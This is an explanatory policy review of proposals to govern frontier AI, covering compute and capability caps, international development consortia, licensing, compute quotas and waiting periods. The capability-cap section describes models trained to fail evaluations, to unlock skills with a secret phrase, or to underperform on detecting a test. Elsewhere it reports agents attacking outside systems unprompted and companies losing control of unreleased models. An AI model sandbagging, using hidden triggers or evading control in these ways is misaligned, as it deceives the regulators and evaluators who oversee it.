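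Many of the innovations took little compute. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no FLOP, usually because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be proven without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Experiments for ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

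Barnett then asked how many innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. Limiting researchers to eight H100s, or to the compute used for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half. Both limits are far stricter than a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would still let a laboratory run any number of small experiments.

The study's count of blocked innovations probably overstates the effect of a cap in one way, because researchers with little compute would have designed experiments that needed less. But the papers leave out failed attempts and much of the later work of proving that a method still helps at full scale, which probably makes caps look less effective than they would be. Among innovations that used significant compute, the FLOP required also rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

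Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team from the University of Chicago, is more favourable to caps because it found that the most valuable advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The two results are compatible if most innovations need little compute but the few most valuable ones need a lot. In that case a cap would slow progress by more than Barnett's count implies, but would not stop it.

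### More inference in place of more training

A training limit also leaves developers free to use more compute on each answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that a 10-fold increase in inference can improve performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training. At that rate, four 10-fold increases in inference, or 10,000-fold in total, would match an 81- to 10,000-fold increase in training. Ord gives an example within that range, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

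The gains often level off after inference has grown a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold, and they are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The cost rises in proportion to the inference, so if an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 10,000 times the inference costs $100. A property company might pay that for an argument that wins an important case, but the tenant on the other side could not pay it for every question.

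Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing threshold regime that imposes a duty on inference. It lists three other ways to get a frontier-level model from a training run below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an already trained model.

The MIRI draft's limit on post-training closes some of these routes, but it permits ordinary fine-tuning. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, 1% is 10^23 FLOP, the most the draft allows. The limit would restrict the heavy reinforcement learning behind some newer reasoning models. Ord puts the post-training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at roughly 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the limit.

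Inference can also produce better training data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, repeatedly used a slow search to find better moves than its network would choose by itself, then trained the network to choose those moves immediately. Eventually the network played at professional level without any search. Ord thinks language models might improve in a similar way but finds it unclear whether this will work. A legal cap on training compute would have to count the operations that produce such data as well as those that adjust the weights.

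Scher and colleagues put few controls on inference because, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption is harder to defend at the end of 2026, when AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that if a model can automate AI research, governments will have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. Controlling who runs a model is much harder, because a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

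### Lowering the limit and restricting research

The simplest remedy for erosion is to keep lowering the threshold. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 3.7 × 10^22 after three to hold the permitted capability constant. If efficiency rose sixtyfold in the first year, the limit would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^22 by the end of that year.

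Under Miotti's treaty, the member states review the threshold at least once a year, which would be too slow at the higher rates. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately if delay would endanger security, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. The technical body can also test new models to see whether the thresholds still fit.

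Each reduction in the threshold brings more people under the law. Sixteen H100-equivalents are already about what a well-funded university laboratory has, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden computing sites become much harder to detect as the hardware needed for a violation shrinks. A government could therefore keep lowering the threshold long after it had lost the ability to enforce it.

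The other remedy is to slow the research that makes lower limits necessary. The MIRI draft would restrict work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread across distant sites, and on better AI chips. It would ban the most sensitive of this research and require monitoring of the rest. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general capability. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary, partly because progress can come in jumps. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Barnett expects that without some restrictions on research, governments could not hold back AI progress for more than a few months.

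The boundary would be difficult to draw because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. Restrictions that rely on tracking human researchers would become much less effective once AI systems did the research. The restrictions would also stop a public laboratory from improving its advisor unless the law exempted it.

IFP would base the threshold on research activity. Its version of pacing would first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If a company crossed the threshold for one of these, the government would give it incentives to move resources to other work, such as running existing models and building applications. That would suit a program of universal public advisors, since the freed chips could serve more people, but it would be an incentive rather than a fixed cap.

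### A limit on measured capability

A cap based on test results would apply to what a model can do, regardless of how its developer achieved it. It would cover a model made capable by a new algorithm or by distillation. If examiners allowed tools and plenty of inference, it would also cover a model that is powerful only when given a long time to think. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability for this reason, and use compute only because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Miotti's treaty allows states to add national rules based on benchmarks.

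A capability limit also fits equal access better than a compute limit does. The law could forbid private models that score above the public advisor, which would close the measured gap by definition. Giving both the same compute limit would not guarantee this, because a private laboratory whose methods are a year ahead could achieve as much with 10^24 FLOP as the public laboratory could with three times that amount.

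The obvious scale to use is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for placing models on such a scale and measuring how much less compute later models need to reach the same score. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A legislature could set the cap at that score.

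But Astra led on mathematics and not on software engineering. A developer could exploit such differences by building a model that was outstanding at law or hacking and mediocre at everything else. Separate limits for each field would make this harder, but they would require many more tests and lead to many more disputes.

The scale can also change. Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical model on November 4, 2026 (*Our latest work*). A revision could suddenly make a lawful model unlawful, so the law would have to name a fixed version of the index and replace it once the best models answered nearly every question correctly.

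Results also depend on which models the examiner sees. Globaia describes an assessment of Anthropic in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the company's own version of the Epoch index. METR found a steeper trend than Anthropic had published, mainly because it included newer models that the company had not released. An index of only public models would miss the systems that a cap most needs to cover.

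A legal cap on measured capability would give developers a reason to want low test scores. A company could train its model to fail certain questions, or to perform at full capability only when the user enters a secret phrase. It could also choose poor prompts or give the model too little time to reason. A model might also detect that it is being tested and underperform without being told to. Inspectors could choose the prompts themselves and briefly retrain the model to bring out hidden skills. They could also use compute records to decide which models to examine more closely, such as one trained with 10^26 FLOP that scores like one trained with 10^24.

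Even an honest capability test is run only after the model exists. Hausenloy and colleagues rejected after-the-fact testing as the main safeguard because a model can improve rapidly during training. The owner may also be unable to prove that a model has been deleted. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, and anyone with access can copy them.

Examiners could instead test copies saved during training and stop the run as the score approached the limit. The MIRI draft already lets its technical body request such copies and order a pause. Forecasts would help examiners decide when to test. Caputo notes that developers can roughly predict a model's average error from its compute and data, but that models sometimes show abilities nobody expected. Later fine-tuning or better tools could also push a finished model past the limit. To be safe, training would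 therefore have to stop some way below the limit, including for a public advisor built under the same rules.

The two kinds of limit can work in sequence. *Beyond Training* recommends compute thresholds as a first screen for models that may be highly capable. A regulator could require permission for every training run above a modest compute threshold, test the model during training, and ban its use if its final capability score was too high. Models trained below the threshold would escape testing, so the regulator would also have to test a sample of them, especially after any large improvement in algorithms.

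## A single international developer as the only source of frontier AI

A cap on private developers does not determine whether anyone else may build more capable AI. MIRI's draft treaty would allow only narrow exceptions. Other proposals reserve development above the cap for an international consortium, a single developer that several states own or control. If the consortium also supplied the public's AI advisor, no company could lawfully buy or build anything better. But the consortium might keep a more capable system for itself, depending on who owns it, who may train models, who decides on a release and what the public receives.

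### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a treaty to create the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the only developer that could lawfully train AI above a compute limit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They suggest that powerful states such as the US and China could champion the consortium, and that every other country should be able to join. Members would require cloud companies to block any other training run above the limit. To keep the ban working for long, they would also have to track AI chips and restrict exports to countries outside the treaty. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would stay legal.

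The consortium would work in one highly secure facility, without an internet connection, in a neutral place such as Singapore. Its scientists would undergo strict background checks, could go to prison for revealing secrets, and would promise not to work on similar projects afterwards. They would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for ways to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. They would slowly move on to more capable models only after succeeding, and would stop if they could not prove those models safe.

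Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first products to reach the public to be scientific advances like AlphaFold's, and they mention a cure for cancer. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have it once the consortium had checked that it was safe. General-purpose systems might follow, and member states would then deploy them and share the economic gains. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, an essay on the same plan, compares it to research on engineering lethal pathogens, which governments ban or confine to very secure laboratories.

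The plan gives no one the right to an AI advisor. The tenant in the eviction case might one day benefit from a new medicine, but would still have to ask a model trained below the limit about the lease. Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify how members would vote on releasing a better model. The developer might even withhold some safety research, because a method that gets the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest existing models far more capable.

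### How the satellite monopoly worked

States have shared control of a strategic technology before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which built the first global network of communications satellites.

In April 1961, the Soviet Union put the first person into space. The United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success. The government also worried about AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the US. AT&T planned a network of medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served rich countries. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and worked with much simpler stations, because it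 wanted to reach poor countries, partly to keep them from turning communist.

In 1962, Congress created COMSAT, a private company with half its shares sold to communications carriers and half to the general public. Two years later the US, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat under an interim agreement. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Each member's votes depended on its telephone traffic, which gave the US 60.1% of the votes at the start and never less than 50.5%. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, the US also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. For some of these, 8.5% was enough if there was still no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not prevent it.

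In exchange for their money, Intelsat's members got satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to the technology and the right to run their own ground stations. Their companies could also win contracts if their price and quality were competitive. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Intelsat's monopoly then weakened. New agreements in 1973 capped the US vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT and set out a procedure for creating separate systems. Intelsat faced competition from national satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It had to cut prices in rich countries, and because its rules forbade price discrimination, poor countries got the same cuts. After the Cold War, the US had less reason to pay for goodwill abroad, and rich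 countries stopped supporting Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

Intelsat's rule against price discrimination worked somewhat like a public floor, since it gave the poorest users the lower prices that competition had brought the richest. Intelsat is weaker evidence for a legal ceiling. Among its founders, only the US had rockets that could launch a satellite, so the others could not easily break away. Armed forces also built their own systems. Intelsat had little to gain from keeping its newest satellite for its own staff, whereas an AI developer can gain a great deal by using its best model before anyone else.

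### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, adapts Intelsat's structure to AI. MacAskill supports the idea only tentatively and expects many of the details to be wrong.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission, with half split equally between countries and half according to population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote.

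Votes are proportional to shares, so the US, with 52%, could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders. The founders together hold 67% of the votes, which is just enough. The US could therefore block any release, and so could any four founders. Selling shares to companies could shift this balance, because company shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% available to them, the US would hold 52 of the 77 remaining votes, or 67.5%, and would need only the consent of five other founders.

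The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as they would otherwise be. Member states would forbid other frontier training unless the project approved it and could verify that the developer was not giving the model the ability to automate much of AI research. So other companies could still train some large models, but not the ones most likely to help them overtake the project.

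Countries in good standing could buy cheap access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers query a model without holding its weights. The project would choose which models to offer this way and could leave out its best. The countries would also get a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The plan doesn't guarantee free use to individuals, so a government that wanted to guarantee its residents a minimum level of access would have to buy it for them.

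### A partnership that controls the chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a public-private partnership between the US, its allies and AI companies. The partners would pool money to build computing clusters too expensive for almost any company. The US government would probably make the decisions, while allies and companies could object or withdraw.

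The partnership would not need a legal ban on rivals to become dominant. Chip makers would give it priority when selling their newest chips, and perhaps eventually sell them only to it. After training a model, the partnership could pass the chips on and buy the next generation. Private developers could join the partnership or build smaller models on their own. Those working on their own would be one generation of chips behind, and Belfield expects the partnership to decide on a new generation every one to two years.

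Belfield describes two ways to give people access to a finished model. The partnership could offer everyone in the participating countries a central API. Or it could send the weights securely to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users. Belfield compares this to a uranium enrichment plant that supplies power stations under inspection.

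A licensed public agency could run the kind of advisor that a public floor requires, although Belfield does not propose free or equal use for everyone. If private licensees received the same model on the same day, the tenant and the property company could consult systems of similar quality. The systems might still differ, since a licensee could fine-tune its copy for property law and sell it only to landlords.

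### Where the capability gap goes

Each of these designs could bring private AI close to the public level, but none makes the public model the best that anyone has.

| Design | What private developers may have | What the public gets | Who may have something better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Models trained below the limit | Discoveries first, perhaps general-purpose models later | The consortium's researchers, later perhaps member states |
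| Intelsat for AGI | Models below the limit, or above it with approval | Paid access to models the project opens | The project and the companies it hires |
| Allied partnership | What they can train on older chips, plus any licensed models | Access through a central API or national licensees | The partnership, and above all the US |

Let R be the best model the consortium has released and M the best model it holds. Suppose that everyone can use R and that it is at least as good as anything private developers may build. Then P, the capability open to the public, equals R, and no law-abiding company has anything better. But B, the best AI that anyone holds, equals M, so there is now a gap of M − R between the consortium and everyone else.

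If the consortium tests its models before release, the public will always have somewhat weaker AI than the consortium does. At the recent pace of progress on Epoch AI's index, six months of testing would leave the public about 8 points behind. This gap would be harmless if researchers used the new model only for tests, but not if a member government used the model to prepare a tax case against a citizen or to negotiate a trade agreement with a country outside the consortium. A monopoly would therefore protect a tenant from a private landlord with better AI, but not necessarily from a public housing authority with better AI.

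The rules that Brinton and Patel propose for companies could also apply to the consortium, which could train and test a stronger model but use only released ones in its research. MAGIC might accept this, since it is meant to move slowly. Intelsat for AGI could hardly do so, because it is meant to manage an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) from inside the project and would need its strongest models for that.

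Voting rules can also widen the gap. Under Forethought's plan, a model stays inside the project until a large majority agrees to deploy it, so four reluctant founders could keep the public on an old model while the project trained better ones. Reversing the default would help. The project could then keep using a model internally only if it released the model or a two-thirds majority voted to withhold it. None of these proposals includes such a rule. It would work badly for a model too dangerous to release, and equality would require the consortium to leave that model unused.

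### Exempting one body from a safety cap

For people who want a cap because advanced AI is dangerous, exempting an international developer may defeat the cap's purpose. If nobody knows how to control a more capable model, one built by an international developer could escape just as one built by a company could. The developer should not exceed the cap unless doing so is clearly safe, and if it is clearly safe, governments will want to exceed the cap for urgent projects of their own. A cap without exceptions is also easier to defend politically. A government may give up a technology that could kill everyone, but it will be less willing to do so if a supposedly more responsible group gets to build it.

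MIRI expects catastrophe if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods, and it makes no exception for a trusted developer. In 2023, Miotti co-wrote the MAGIC paper but also published a draft treaty with no exemption for MAGIC. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

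MAGIC's defenders could reply that the consortium would not use present methods, since its main task would be to replace them with safer ones. But Hausenloy and colleagues concede that safer designs have little empirical evidence behind them and may be less capable than ordinary models. They want a monopoly partly because they expect unsafe systems to win in open competition.

A sole developer would also find it easier to pause. When several companies are racing, each has reason to fear that the others will overtake it if it pauses. Forethought thinks the ability to pause for even a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. Some dangers also depend on who has the model, since one that could help a terrorist make a pathogen is less dangerous in a guarded laboratory than on sale to anyone.

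The exemption therefore makes most sense as protection against racing and misuse. It is much harder to justify as protection against the developer losing control of its own model, unless the consortium actually stops when it cannot prove safety. This objection applies more strongly to Intelsat for AGI than to MAGIC, because Intelsat for AGI would fund larger training runs, which would speed up AI development, and would eventually build superintelligence. MacAskill would accept getting AGI earlier in exchange for more control over how it arrives.

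### Power in one institution

Whoever controlled the only frontier developer would have AI that no company or other state could match. Forethought counts the concentration and abuse of power among the main disadvantages of an international project compared with regulated private companies. One fear is that the US would seize the data centres once the project had built AGI. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, but the US denied them access to the bomb after the war.

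Forethought's plan includes technical safeguards against a seizure. Half the computing capacity would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding member could shut down the data centres with kill switches. If it is technically feasible, the plan would also encrypt each model's weights and give every founder a part, so that decrypting the model would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Splitting the weights probably protects a stored model better than a running one, because the chips need usable weights to produce answers. The kill switches cover running models, but the US would physically control those on its own territory.

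Founders would also have a say in the model's character, because limits on its basic instructions count as a major decision. Forethought suggests that these limits should prevent the model from being loyal to any one country or person.

A coalition may be safer than a single government for political reasons too. Each member fears domination by the others, so it has reason to insist on checks. Belfield argues that a leader would struggle to plan a surprise attack in secret if allies and companies had to take part. Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgments, and no allied AI project has yet existed to check them against.

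*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes giving an international organisation control of compute and relying on deterrence between states. It builds partly on MAGIC and extends an earlier strategy in which states deter rivals from attempting AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects.

All these checks protect the members from each other better than they protect everyone else. The members could be satisfied with the checks on one another and still agree to keep the best model from the public. The nine founding countries of Intelsat for AGI have less than a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill calls the group unrepresentative and unjust to most of humanity, but thinks a small coalition may be the only feasible alternative to control by one country.

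### International projects without a monopoly

Many proposals for an international AI project include no ban on private rivals. Their supporters often call for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but disagree on what it would do. *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* cites a count by the Simon Institute of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name. Some would test models for safety or build European computing capacity, while others would train frontier models. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage uses the phrase for a plan close to a monopoly, in which frontier developers merge their work into a single secure and transparent project.

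*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes an additional developer belonging to "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing capacity but too little for any of them to keep up with the US and China alone. In one dataset, the G7 countries other than the US had computing capacity equal to about 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, against 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the US. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster to run it more than $20 billion. They propose that the bridge powers share these costs and recruit researchers back from abroad. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the US and China.

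The member states would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and the founders would decide whether to license a model, run it centrally or release it openly. Domestic companies would get guaranteed, cheap access. Abecassis and colleagues also think members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold a model from everyone. That is plausible if release is the default, but under a rule like Forethought's, the same disagreement would keep the model inside the project.

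If a project like this gave access to residents as well as companies, it could raise the minimum level of AI available to the public to that of its released models without banning anything. The public might still be behind American and Chinese developers, since Abecassis and colleagues aim for results "at or near the frontier" while spending less than the leaders.

Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, connect the same kind of cooperation to public access. They want middle powers to expand services such as the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit that lets people anywhere use Apertus and other open models on the web. They also want them to pool energy, computing capacity, data and talent to close the gap with frontier models. Cost is a serious obstacle. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, argues that governments would have to pay because middle powers' capital markets are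 too shallow, and that no government could cover the cost alone. Leicht presents the essay as a plan and, for sceptics, as a demonstration of why such a project would never work.

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, one or several companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people and states around the world. Poor people could buy few shares or none, but *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* relays Bostrom's argument that ownership would still be less unequal than under a project that represents only the US. Bostrom compares the two on the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and values near 1 mean that very few people own everything. Global share ownership would score perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If Americans, who make up 4.2% of the world's population, held equal stakes in a national project and everyone else had none, the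 score would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

Bostrom also thinks that property law could protect foreign investors better than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, but the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, including foreign-owned shares. This counts against Intelsat for AGI, whose smaller members would depend on the US keeping its word. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and criticisms*, some critics say that companies might be nationalised anyway or that the model would not do enough. Bostrom replies that the arrangement is temporary and should be compared with other politically realistic options.

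Owning shares in a company does not give anyone the right to use its best model. The company would choose what to sell, to whom and at what price, and shareholders might earn more if it used the model only internally. The US could also license a single company to develop AGI and forbid all others, which Bostrom's governance model permits but does not require. That would put a private company in the consortium's position, with foreign shareholders in place of member states.

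## Licences, waiting periods and compute quotas for private developers

Governments can also leave frontier development to private companies and restrict what those companies do with their models. They could require official permission at certain stages, make companies wait before using a new model for research, or reserve part of each company's compute for customers. Most proposals made in 2026 are meant to slow dangerous progress rather than equalise access, but they would also change the capability gap.

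### Permission to train, to use and to release

A licensing regime requires private developers to get official permission to train, use or release models above a threshold. Its effect on equality depends mainly on which of these stages needs permission.

A company has to apply for a training licence before the run starts. If the regulator refuses, the model never exists, so neither B (the best AI that anyone holds) nor P (the best AI that the public can use) goes up. But the regulator has to decide before anyone knows how capable the model will be.

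If internal use requires a licence, a company can train and test a model but needs permission before its staff use it for work such as writing code for the next model. Refusing the licence stops a law-abiding company from benefiting from the model, but the weights still exist, and someone could steal them or run them secretly.

A release licence applies only when a company wants to give outsiders access, so on its own it can reduce the capability available to the public without limiting the models the company uses internally. Suppose the best public model scores 100 on a capability index and a company finishes one that scores 110. If the regulator blocks the release, the company's staff can use the better model while everyone else stays at 100. If the regulator also withdraws the current public model, and the next best scores 92, the gap grows from 10 points to 18.

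Anthropic has voluntarily done something similar. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. After a 14-day wait, its researchers can still use such a model to develop the next one. The pause may well be justified, but while it lasts, any new frontier model Anthropic finishes can add to B without adding to P.

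In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders to require independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The groups complained in their letter that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

### The call for pacing

Many current proposals follow *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP identified three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should prepare to control its pace. The letter gives no specific evidence for these claims,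 and its request could cover many policies.

On the first claim, IFP reports that the length of software tasks models can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months. It also cites a simple forecast by the evaluator METR that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In August, it was less clear whether partial automation had already sped up progress. Anthropic's tests showed a steeper trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no change.

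Because of this uncertainty, IFP would wait until a company crossed a threshold before offering it incentives to move resources to customers, new applications or safety work. IFP hopes that people who disagree about the danger could still agree on a threshold, since sceptics would expect no company to reach it. AI could also keep improving much faster than it does today.

IFP also treats the gap between internal and public models as a danger in itself. A company whose internal models are far ahead of public ones could gain much economic power, or an advantage in hacking or persuasion, though IFP calls these risks speculative. Its remedy would give customers more computing capacity but would not require a company to sell them its best model.

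Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice. Leicht distinguishes limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a company must meet before it continues, and limits on how much progress companies can make at a time. Leicht would combine these in sequence, and expects that without a worked-out plan, frightened politicians will choose something blunt, such as shutting down a laboratory or two.

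### A pause and compute quotas

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers four more specific options for reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe. The group produced them in August 2026 after most of a week of brainstorming and calls them tentative. It suggests starting with the simplest, a temporary pause in improving frontier models, including internal ones.

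The government could enforce a pause by making companies use all their compute to answer outside customers' requests. Any compute that customers didn't use would have to sit idle. A strict version would also ban internal use, so a company could profit from its best model only by selling access to it. That would tend to close the gap, although the company could still sell to only a few rich clients. Companies could also generate training data before the pause, and their engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently during it. The project describes the pause as a stopgap.

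The second option is a pair of quotas. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results and code it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including making models more capable, or 50,000 H100-equivalents for a company that has a million.

A company could evade the customer quota by having an outside firm use its model to generate training data and then buying that data. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data.

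Officials can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and many studies do both. The publication rule gives companies little reason to disguise other research as safety work, because a company that has to publish everything pays the whole cost of any advance and shares the benefit with its competitors. But the company may keep its best code out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which makes the experiments less useful. The project suggests starting with a 5% quota, allowing some exceptions to publication, and raising the quota to 25% once the rules work.

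Quotas would let the public use more AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which a company reduces the share of its compute it uses for capability research from 64% to 19% and increases the share it uses to serve customers from 19% to 51%. Customers then get nearly 2.7 times as much compute.

However, a quota doesn't determine which customers get the compute or which model they can use. The company could sell its entire 70% to large firms, or serve the public an old model and keep a better one for its research. A government that wanted to guarantee some public access could reserve a tenth of the customer quota, or 7% of the company's compute, for a free public advisor, though the AI Futures Project does not propose this.

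Quotas might also narrow the gap by slowing the leaders. If the public's lag stays the same, halving the speed of progress halves the gap. But a quota limits the share of compute that a company can use for research, so the amount it allows grows with the company's total. A company whose total compute grows tenfold can do as much research with 5% of it as it once could with 50%.

Safety research and customers can also compete for the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Cutting capability research delays the better services customers would get once the frontier work is finished. If those services are valuable enough, the loss is smaller when the compute comes from customers.

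In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. These results depend heavily on the assumed values, but they show how a safety policy might take away the compute that a universal public advisor needs.

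### Doing research with older models

Under the third option, a company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. In early 2026, AI was improving by about 16 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index. At that pace, the newest model allowed for research would be 12 points behind the company's best. If progress were twice as fast, the gap would be 24 points. The rule therefore restricts research more when AI is improving faster, which the AI Futures Project considers an advantage. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development might also accept the rule, since they would expect it to restrict research only slightly.

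A company that cannot use its new model for research for nine months has a strong reason to sell it in the meantime. The project expects this to produce a "negative internal-public gap", in which the public uses a model before the company's AI researchers do, reversing the usual order. Society would then have time to react before the model helped create a stronger one.

Whether the public gets a model first depends on how long the company takes to release it. OpenAI took seven months to release GPT-4, so a nine-month wait before the company could use it for AI research would have given the public access two months before OpenAI's researchers. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the researchers would have had it four or five months before the public.

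This is also narrower than a legal ceiling, because it restricts AI research but not the company's other uses of a model. A company could still keep a model off the market and use it from the first day to prepare lawsuits or plan investments. The release requirement that Dwarkesh Patel would add to a waiting period addresses this more directly, though it would not make access affordable.

The rule would be hard to apply because auditors would have to decide when a model is assisting AI research. Exceptions for testing and safety work would be useful, but companies could abuse them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) adds that companies could break such a rule on unmonitored computers, so enforcing it requires a verified account of how they use their compute.

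### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei took up the idea of pacing in September. He argued that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. In his view, models had become a good source of evidence by 2026, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

One reason for the change was that a group of OpenAI agents had attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's, without being instructed to. Amodei worried that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

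The September essay proposed outside evaluators working inside companies, cooperation among democratic governments and AI companies, and then coordination with authoritarian states such as China. Pacing did not mean halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable but asked for a federal law with a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

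The speed limit is the 60- to 90-day wait that Patel's release rule builds on. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a government agency could extend it substantially. Amodei also wants companies to assess risks whenever they begin training or internally deploying a frontier model, and wants the government to be able to block training, internal use and release. Parekh notes that these rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

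Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own waiting period will be 14 days, compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends the law require. Amodei calls this an experiment and may extend it. Safety and security researchers can use a new model during the wait. Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety, security and related work.

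The words "significantly greater capabilities" could create a loophole. A company might improve its model in ten small steps and argue that none was significant. The regulator would need to compare each new version with the last one that had completed the waiting period.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Amodei's offer of a 14-day wait absurdly short. Häggström compares the danger to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop, but Amodei's offer amounts to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Even if Anthropic needed six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, six waits would add only 84 days.

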